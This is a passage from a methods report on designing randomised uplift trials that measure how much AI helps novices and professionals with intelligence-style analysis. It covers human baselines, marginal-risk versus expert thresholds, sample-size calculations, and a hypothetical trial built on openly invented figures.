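Authors of reports have one advantage over people in a trial, which is that they can stay silent. Suppose an analyst considers ten possible forecasts. She knows enough about six of them to get an average score of 0.03, and on the other four she can do no better than say 50%, which scores 0.25. If she publishes only the six, her record is 0.03. In a trial that makes her answer all ten, her score is

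$$\frac{6 \times 0.03 + 4 \times 0.25}{10} = 0.118$$

Her knowledge is the same, but her score is almost four times as high. Mandel and Barnes tested whether vague forecasts and unclear outcomes could have distorted their results, but no such test can recover forecasts that analysts never wrote down.

The record's size is also less of an advantage than it seems. The 1,514 forecasts came from 15 specialists on the Middle East and Africa, most of them with postgraduate degrees. More forecasts give a more precise estimate of those 15 people's accuracy, but they don't make the group more representative of analysts elsewhere, let alone of students or stalkers.

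### Why researchers can't reuse the old questions

If difficulty is the main obstacle, the natural solution is to give the AI-assisted students the analysts' questions. But the published Canadian data omit them, and the few examples in print refer to "Country X" and "Group Y".

Releasing the full text wouldn't help much. The questions concern events up to about 2012, and a current model's training data includes many of the outcomes, a problem called temporal leakage. The students may remember some of the events too, and both arms could look up the rest. Removing the names would make recall harder, but nobody can sensibly estimate the chance that one unnamed country will attack another.

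A model trained only on text from before 2005 wouldn't know the outcomes, but it wouldn't be the model the company wants to test. An agency could use old questions whose answers are still secret, as long as it ran the model on its own secure computers. The agency would still have to find analysts who didn't know the answers.

### The trouble with students

A randomised control arm avoids all of these problems because both groups answer the same questions under the same conditions. The result is internally valid, meaning that the AI caused the difference within the study. Defenders of the published record can fairly object that a control arm of students has little external validity, meaning that the result may not hold for other people and settings. If AI cuts the students' score from 0.16 to 0.12, an agency still doesn't know what AI would do for an analyst who has followed one country for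 ten years. She might gain less because she already knows the information the model provides, or more because she can spot its mistakes.

The evidence on analysts and students gives no simple rule for estimating one group's performance from the other's, and a researcher can't assume that professionals will always do better. Dutch analysts and cadets ignored contrary evidence much less often than people at a British university did, but American intelligence agents were more easily swayed by the wording of a choice than students were.

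The objection is much weaker if the trial is about misuse by amateurs, because students may resemble those amateurs more than analysts do. Students still aren't a perfect match. Paskov and colleagues note that stand-ins differ systematically from real attackers in motives, incentives and constraints.

### Using the record as a check

Researchers can keep the control arm and also have a small group of professionals answer the same new questions. Mandel proposes a similar test for the American agencies, in which analysts working in their usual way, alone or in small teams, would answer the same questions as the prediction market. In the company's trial, the results might look like this:

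| Group, all answering the same 60 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.16 |
| Students with AI | 0.12 |
| Professionals without AI | 0.11 |

The first two rows give the uplift, and the third shows that AI brought the students most of the way to a professional standard. The comparison with the Canadian record would not have shown either result.

A small professional group gives only a rough benchmark. Suppose analysts' average scores typically differ by about 0.05. The average for ten analysts then has a margin of error of about 0.036, so these ten could really be better or worse than the AI-assisted students. Forty analysts would reduce the margin to about 0.016. These margins account for the choice of analysts but not for the luck of which events happen.

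Researchers can still use the published record to check whether the professionals' results are plausible. If experienced analysts do no better than the base rate on questions about the next six months, the researchers should ask whether the questions were unusually hard or the analysts weren't trying. The Canadian forecasts were too cautious, so if the analysts in the study are badly overconfident, they may be working differently because they have no manager to answer to. Researchers can catch only large problems like these this way, because published skill scores range from below zero for the American reports to 0.69 for the Canadian ones.

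*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a finding by Wei and colleagues, who argue for more rigorous human baselines, that developers may claim a model is "above human average" without defining the expertise of the humans. This is a reason to describe any comparison group carefully. Under the standard, developers should also report how they recruited these people, how they drew out their best performance, and how the human test differed from the AI's. A company that used the Canadian record could describe the analysts well, but it couldn't fully explain the differences between the tests without seeing the questions. It could more honestly explain why there is no suitable human baseline and present the record as an alternative point of comparison, which the standard allows.

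### Who would have done the work without AI?

The professional group is useful only if professionals are relevant to the threat or benefit the trial is studying. No published standard appears to match human baselines to the different people who might use AI for intelligence analysis, but other fields have partial models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds a separate no-AI baseline for each scenario, and the scenarios differ in target, method and attacker capability, which has three levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that refers to a "non-subject matter expert" for weapons and a "moderately skilled actor" for cyberattacks. In both cases, the policy counts only help beyond what public research and tools already provide.

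The same approach suggests different baselines for four users of analysis:

| User | Main comparison, without the new AI | Most important measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lone stalker | One novice with search engines and people-search sites | Success on a single target, and the time it takes |
| Small armed group | A team of novices, perhaps with one skilled member | Share of teams that succeed |
| Private investigator | An experienced investigator with current tools | Cost per correct answer |
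| State service | A team with managerial review, or a pool of forecasts | Accuracy for warnings, scale for surveillance |

**A lone stalker** cares about one person, so the ability to search for thousands is of little use to him. Accuracy on that one target matters most, but so does persistence. Suppose that an unaided novice has a 10% chance of finding an address in an evening, that AI raises this to 40%, and that each evening is an independent attempt. After one evening the gap is 30 percentage points. After 20 evenings, the unaided novice has succeeded with a probability of

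$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

and the one with AI almost certainly has. A two-hour trial would overstate how much AI changes the eventual outcome for someone so determined, although finding a victim in two days instead of ten is a serious harm in itself. An expert comparison is worth adding, because the stalker's other option may be to hire an investigator. That costs money and means that someone else knows what he is doing.

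Individual novices are too weak a baseline because members of a small armed group can divide up the reading and argue about what it means. Researchers should therefore randomise whole teams. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that forecasters who interacted in teams of roughly 10 to 15 were more accurate than people working independently in each of the four years of the American tournament. A clandestine group would probably be smaller, and every new member is another potential informer, so it would be useful to know whether three people with AI do as well as five without it. An average score could miss the danger. If AI helps one team in 20 solve a problem that no unaided team can solve, the average barely changes, but one successful group may be enough to cause a disaster.

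A private investigator is already an expert, so comparing her with a novice would credit the AI with her own skill. The fair control is a similar investigator with the databases, search tools and older AI that she uses today. Her accuracy on a typical case may hardly change, in which case cost matters more. Suppose she charges $1,000 per case and gets 90% of cases right, or about $1,100 per correct answer. The AI agent that identified forum users was right for 67% of them at no more than $4 per attempt, or at most about $6 per correct answer. The tasks differ, so the figures only illustrate the calculation, but a price drop on that scale would bring in customers who could never have afforded an investigator. It would also harm people who were wrongly identified. About one in ten of the names the agent offered was wrong, or roughly 25 people among the 338 cases.

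**A state service** is the closest match to the Canadian record, which also reflects an organisation's work. To warn of war, the service needs to know whether AI makes its best existing process more accurate. For surveillance, it may already be able to profile anyone it chooses, so the important number is how many people it can profile in a week.

### Pools and shared mistakes

A service that wants the strongest human baseline for forecasting should pool its analysts' probabilities. Mellers and colleagues describe research in which the average of just five well-chosen people was accurate across many subjects. They also cite evidence that people whose forecasts are closest to the group's average tend to be among the most accurate, so researchers can choose a strong group before any outcomes are known.

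Averaging helps almost entirely by cancelling out *noise*, the scattered errors that differ from person to person. This creates a complication for uplift trials, because people who consult the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose that part of each person's squared error is shared by everyone in the arm and the rest is independent:

| | Shared error | Individual error | One person | Pool of ten |
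|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.080 | 0.026 |
| With AI | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.032 |

Averaging ten answers divides the individual error by ten and leaves the shared error unchanged. In this invented example, AI makes the pooled forecast less accurate, although it makes each analyst more accurate. No trial of intelligence analysis appears to have tested for this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that AI will help an agency that already pools its analysts' forecasts just because it helps them individually.

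The best way to pool forecasts may also differ between the arms. Mellers and colleagues found that pushing average forecasts towards 0% or 100% helped most when forecasters had different information. Superforecaster teams shared so much information that their forecasts did not need this adjustment. Forecasts from people who use the same AI might also need less of it, so applying a formula designed for independent forecasters to both arms could put the AI arm at a disadvantage.

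### Added risk or expert performance?

People who agree on who the user is can still disagree about what to measure. They can either estimate *marginal risk*, the increase in risk relative to a chosen baseline, or ask whether the AI, or a person using it, performs as well as an expert.

Supporters of marginal risk argue that a model adds little danger if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument about models that anyone can download. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also prefers marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, but insists on measuring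 the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Suppose 1,000 novices and 20 experts each try to track down a victim. AI raises the novices' success rate from 2% to 10% and the experts' from 80% to 90%, so the novices find 80 more victims and the experts find 2 more. The novices with AI are still far below expert level, so a test that measured only whether they had reached it might miss most of the added harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore proposes basing thresholds on expected harm and separately estimating the harm that would occur without AI.

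The weakness of marginal risk is that it depends on a baseline that can change. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparing only with the latest models can let small increases in risk add up unnoticed, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes another danger, that each company could act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

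An expert standard is harder to shift in this way, and it addresses whether people still need to recruit an expert, which marginal risk can obscure. It is also cheaper to apply, since developers can test a model against an expert panel without recruiting hundreds of novices. But a model's performance on its own is an uncertain guide to what people will do with it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing a model alone would greatly underestimate misuse risks, because the danger comes from a person and an AI working together. The Amazon weapons trial suggests that such testing can also overestimate risk, since the AI's instruction often reached expert quality but most types of plan showed no material uplift.

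The two approaches can share a trial. The control arm measures the added capability, an expert panel shows how close the users have come to professional work, and estimates of how many people would misuse the system allow researchers to estimate risk from the added capability. Researchers still need to state the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world with roughly the technology of 2023 with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Comparison with existing models shows what a new release adds for a stalker choosing a tool today, but only the 2023 baseline shows how much easier AI as a whole has made it to find someone.

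## A worked design for an uplift trial of analysis

Suppose a research group wants to know how much a current AI system helps untrained adults with intelligence-style analysis, and how close it brings their work to that of professionals. The trial below is hypothetical, and its scores, wages and costs are invented, but its sample sizes come from standard formulas. Most of its design choices follow the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* or the solutions that practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues at RAND. Nobody has tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

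### Three tasks

**The aggregation task** uses 400 invented news reports, police notices and company records about the bombing of a railway bridge. Participants have three hours, or 27 seconds per document, so they have to search as well as read. The researchers plant 20 facts, some of which can be found only by linking several documents. They also ask four questions whose correct answer is "none", because the AI tool in the German trial got questions like that wrong. To discourage guessing, they score each participant on the number of correct findings minus the number of false ones.

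The documents must stay private until the trial ends. In the novice biology trial, Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to one set of questions early because a few participants had found the exact questions online. For this trial, the researchers also write a second plot, about a kidnapping, and give it to half of each arm, so that the result doesn't depend on a single story. Practitioners suggested that organisations share a library of tasks to spread the cost, though every extra user makes a leak more likely. One practitioner proposed using AI agents as pilot participants, which could expose accidental links between invented characters before any person reads the documents.

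**The probability task** has ten short cases and a one-hour limit. Each case fits on one page, so that reading speed hardly matters. Here is an example with three militant groups:

| | Share of past attacks | Uses this device | Claims attacks within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Group B | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| Group C | 15% | 70% | 30% |

Investigators find the device, and someone claims the attack within a day without naming a group. According to the page, the two clues are independent within each group. Multiplying across each row gives 0.025 for A, 0.056 for B and 0.0315 for C. Dividing each by their total gives 22%, 50% and 28%. Someone who looks only at past attacks will name A, and someone who looks only at the two clues will name C.

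The score is the average gap between a participant's probabilities and the correct ones, and the form accepts only answers that total 100%. A current AI system can do the required arithmetic almost instantly, so the task mostly tests whether people recognise what to calculate. It reveals little about how well people judge when nobody knows the percentages.

**The forecasting task** uses new questions that resolve within three months. Each person answers 60 of them in two three-hour sessions. Sixty questions would be too few for the whole trial, because both arms depend on the same events. Suppose the arms' average probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, on independent events with a 30% chance. Luck in which events happen then gives the difference in Brier scores a margin of error of about 0.023, however many people take part. The researchers therefore write 240 questions,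 divide them into four sets, and give each set to equal numbers of people in both arms. That reduces the margin to

$$1.96 \times \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7}}{\sqrt{240}} \approx 0.012$$

without giving anyone more work.

### Who gets which tools

| Group | Size | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Search only (control arm) | 107 people | Modern document search, machine translation, a spreadsheet |
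| Search plus AI | 107 people | The same tools plus the AI system |
| AI alone | 30 runs | The same documents and tools, without human help |
| Professionals | 40 analysts | The same tools as the control arm |

Everyone can also use the web for the forecasts. The researchers assign the 214 untrained people at random to the first two groups and use the other groups as reference points. Thirty runs show how much the AI system's answers vary, but they are all attempts by one system.

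Researchers often describe the control condition too briefly. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on reporting medical trials, cites a review of 214 trials in children that described standard care less completely than the treatment. The guidance recommends that researchers specify what "usual care" consisted of. "Internet access" is an equally vague description of the control arm in an uplift trial.

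Both arms use the same interface, with the AI switched off for the control arm, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. Otherwise, a gain from a better layout could be mistaken for a gain from the model. This makes the trial less realistic, because people outside it would use the AI system's own interface.

### Rules to fix in advance

Before assignment, everyone spends two hours in total taking a short test of document analysis, reporting how much they have used AI, and training in both search and AI. The researchers then randomise participants within groups of similar AI experience, so that one arm doesn't end up with most of the skilled users.

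Participants will know whether they have the AI. Those without it may become discouraged and put in less effort, which would exaggerate the measured uplift, or work harder to prove themselves, which would shrink it. Recording active working time in both arms can reveal either reaction. The guidelines also suggest giving the control group access to the AI after the study.

The software records when each participant enters a finding, so the researchers can compare scores after one hour as well as after three. The AI system stays the same throughout the trial, as practitioners proposed. If the developer won't guarantee a fixed version, the researchers could store a downloadable model themselves, though it might not be the one people use in practice.

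Participants work in supervised rooms on supplied laptops. During the aggregation and probability tasks, the control arm's laptops have no internet connection. The forecasting task requires the live web, so its result is more exposed to contamination. Afterwards, the researchers offer an amnesty for cheating, as practitioners have suggested.

The main analysis compares people by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the rules. Suppose 10% of the control arm secretly use AI and 10% of the AI arm never touch it. AI use then differs between the arms by 80 percentage points instead of 100. If the AI arm finds 4 more facts on average, the gain for people whose use of AI depended on their assignment is

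$$\frac{4}{0.8} = 5$$

This assumes that the assignment affected scores only by changing who used AI. The researchers report both numbers.

A computer can mark the answer forms. Participants also write a one-page assessment, which two graders score without knowing which arm the participant was in. The guidelines suggest a minimum of 0.70 on a standard measure of agreement between graders. The graders may recognize AI-assisted prose, so they also guess which arm each assessment came from. If they guess much better than chance, their scores are less trustworthy.

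Finally, the researchers register an analysis plan with one main outcome, the aggregation score. If they tested 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups at the usual 0.05 threshold, they should expect two or three false positives even if the AI had no effect ($48 \times 0.05 = 2.4$). The plan also lists ways the AI might do harm, such as persuading people to accept links that don't exist.

The guidelines recommend that researchers publish their data, instructions, prompts and marking rules, but a future model could then learn the answers from its training data. A company testing for misuse may also refuse to release the details. Practitioners proposed tiered access, in which the public sees the main results and vetted reviewers see more. With two plots, the researchers could publish one and keep the other for a repeat of the trial.

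### How many people?

The number of people depends on how small an effect the trial needs to detect. Researchers usually express this as a *standardised difference*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. If aggregation scores have a standard deviation of 4 facts, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of 2 facts. The number needed in each arm is approximately

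$$n = \frac{2(z_\alpha + z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the standardised difference. *Power* is the chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for 80% power. The *significance level* is the chance of a statistically significant result if the AI has no effect. For a two-sided test, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 at the usual level of 0.05 and 2.81 at 0.005, the level the guidelines propose for new claims about AI.

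| Standardised difference | People per arm at 0.05 | People per arm at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 167 |
| **0.5** | **63** | **107** |
| 1.0 | 16 | 27 |

This trial uses 107 participants per arm, which falls short of the guidelines' advice to plan for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 when there are no good earlier estimates. Paying participants $30 an hour for 12 hours costs about $45,000 with 63 per arm, $77,000 with 107 and $213,000 with 296. These figures exclude the professionals, the staff and any allowance for dropouts.

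The stricter threshold is controversial. *Statistical significance*, an article on medical imaging research, estimates that designs like this one would need a 70% larger sample, and argues that a lower threshold makes research harder without guaranteeing better research. Leung, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of lowering the study design significance threshold to 0.005*, examined the designs of 125 mid-stage medical studies and found a median increase in sample size of 111% and a median delay of 2.65 years. Such a delay would make an AI trial pointless, since the model would be long out of date.

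A strict threshold also doesn't stop researchers from trying different analyses until one works. *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility* (2017) calculates that even a modest amount of this could leave more than a fifth of positive findings false at a threshold of 0.005. This strengthens the case for registering the analysis.

The stricter threshold can be dangerous for a company testing for misuse, because with 63 people per arm and a threshold of 0.005, the trial would miss a true difference of 0.5 about half the time. The company should look at the largest uplift that the confidence interval allows, rather than treat a non-significant result as evidence of safety.

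Small trials can detect only very large effects. The German trial had arms of 14 and 15. At the 0.05 level and 80% power, the smallest difference that arms of this size can reliably detect is

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{14}+\frac{1}{15}} \approx 1.04$$

or more than 4 facts on this trial's scale. If the true difference were 0.5, such a trial would find it only about 27% of the time. It would also exaggerate it, because with so few people a result has to reach about 0.73 to count as significant.

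A smaller trial can still be useful. *Current sample size conventions* argues that a study's value rises gradually with its size, with no sharp line between adequate and inadequate. A trial that recruits 90 people per arm instead of 107 has a slightly wider margin of error and can add to later evidence.

According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between two groups takes about four times the sample needed to test for the effect itself. To test whether AI helps professionals less than novices, the researchers would need about 428 people per arm, half of them professionals. At $120 an hour, the professionals' time alone would cost over $600,000. This trial can't test that because it has only 40 professionals, all working without AI.

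### Many answers from few people

It is tempting to recruit fewer people and ask each of them more questions. More questions do help, because they measure each person's ability more precisely. But they don't make the people a better sample of everyone else. If $n$ people in an arm each answer $m$ questions, the variance of the arm's average is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{m}\right)$$

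Say that the variance between people is 1 and the variance between one person's answers is 4:

| People in the arm | Questions each | Total answers | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.023 |
| 15 | 40 | 600 | 0.073 |
| 15 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.067 |

Of the two arms with 600 answers, the one with 15 people has a margin of error 1.8 times as wide as the other's. Asking those 15 people unlimited questions would barely narrow it. An analysis that treated the 600 answers as coming from 600 independent people would miss this difference.

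In some designs, repeated measurements can more easily make up for having fewer people. *Power Contours*, a study of experiments in psychology and neuroscience, cites simulations in which researchers could use fewer people and measure each one more often with almost no loss of power, as long as the true effect had the same direction for everyone. Having participants alternate between working with and without AI, as some did in the novice biology trial, also reduces the number of people needed, but they may use ideas they got from the AI in the sessions without it.

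Adding people without adding test items doesn't work either. When each person works under both conditions, the extra people eventually stop raising statistical power, according to *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects*, a replication study in the psychology of language.

### Choosing a measure of effect

A trial can have plenty of people and still mislead through the way it expresses its result. In the novice biology trial, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which allows three quite different descriptions:

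| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 17% − 5% | 12 percentage points |
| Ratio | 17% / 5% | 3.4 |
| Odds ratio | (0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95) | About 3.9 |

The published odds ratio was 4.16. The gap may come partly from rounding and partly from statistical adjustment. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* explains that adjusting for other factors changes what an odds ratio measures, but not what a ratio of probabilities measures.

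Reading 4.16 as a multiplier becomes absurd when scores start high. Experts who already get 94% of answers right can't do four times as well. For them, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives

$$\frac{0.94}{0.06} \times 4.16 \approx 65.2 \qquad \frac{65.2}{1+65.2} \approx 98.5\%$$

so the same odds ratio that means roughly 12 points for the novices means 4.5 points for the experts.

Medical researchers have the same problem. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial on premature babies in which a bad outcome occurred in 94.3% of one subgroup's control arm and 89.0% of its treatment arm. The odds ratio was 0.49, which a careless reader could take to mean that the treatment halved the risk, when it cut the risk by 6%. Knol and colleagues found 24 trials that gave an odds ratio for the main outcome, and none of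 the trial reports included a warning about this.

The experts' 94% also shows a *ceiling effect*, because their scores can't rise by more than 6 points however good the AI is. Those points may still matter, since going from 94% to 98.5% removes three-quarters of the errors. If every error sends police to the wrong house, that is a large improvement. To measure it well, researchers need harder questions or many more of them. In this trial, a pilot checks that unaided people find roughly a third to a half of the planted facts, which leaves room for scores to rise or fall.

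No single measure of effect is enough. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* notes that relative measures usually carry over better to groups with a different starting point, but can make an effect on a rare outcome sound larger than it is. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for reporting medical trials, asks for both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, only 8% to 20% of published trials in earlier reviews gave both.

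A trial of analysis should report each group's actual score, the difference between the groups with its confidence interval, the time people took and the total cost. It can also report a ratio, as long as readers can see the scores used to calculate it.

### Three possible results

Here are three invented outcomes. The aggregation scores are out of 20:

| Result | Search only | Search plus AI | AI alone | Professionals |
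|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better reading:** aggregation score | 7 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| **Better reading:** Brier score | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| **Unused ability:** aggregation score | 7 | 8 | 17 | 12 |
| **Faster work:** aggregation score | 18 | 18.2 | 19 | 18.5 |
| **Faster work:** minutes taken | 170 | 60 | 5 | 120 |

The AI arm's 6-point gain in aggregation, with a margin of error of about 1.1, would establish that this AI system greatly improved how well these people found and combined facts in three hours. The forecasting gain of only 0.005 wouldn't establish that AI fails to help with inference. If people's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the margin of error for that gain is about 0.018, so a useful improvement of 0.02 is still possible.

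The result also would not show that untrained people with AI are better than professionals. Their 1-point lead is smaller than the margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the professionals were working without their usual files and colleagues. A company worried about misuse should still take the result seriously, because the people with AI may well have reached a professional standard on this task.

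**Unused ability.** If the AI scores 17 alone but people with access to it gain only 1 point, give or take 1.1, an average uplift of more than about 2 points is unlikely for users with two hours of training. The system could still be unsafe to release, because anyone who learned to hand it the whole task might score close to 17. The activity logs could help explain the gap. A little practice might quickly change the result if participants rejected correct answers, as might a better interface if they never asked the right questions.

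An agency could instead consider letting the AI do the first search alone. Before doing so, it would need to know which facts the AI missed and how many false links it reported, because a net score of 17 could mean 17 correct findings and no false ones, or 19 correct and 2 false.

**Faster work.** Nearly everyone found nearly everything, so the test was too easy to reveal much about accuracy, and the pilot should have caught this. The more informative result is that people with AI reached the same standard 110 minutes sooner. With labor at $30 an hour and AI fees of $5 per case, the cost per case falls from $85 to $35. This comparison is fair only if participants can leave when they finish and still get the full session's pay. Otherwise, the control arm has a reason to work slowly.

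The time saving applies to a case that unaided people can almost solve in three hours. On a harder case, the AI might save no time, or it might find an answer that people in the control arm would never reach.
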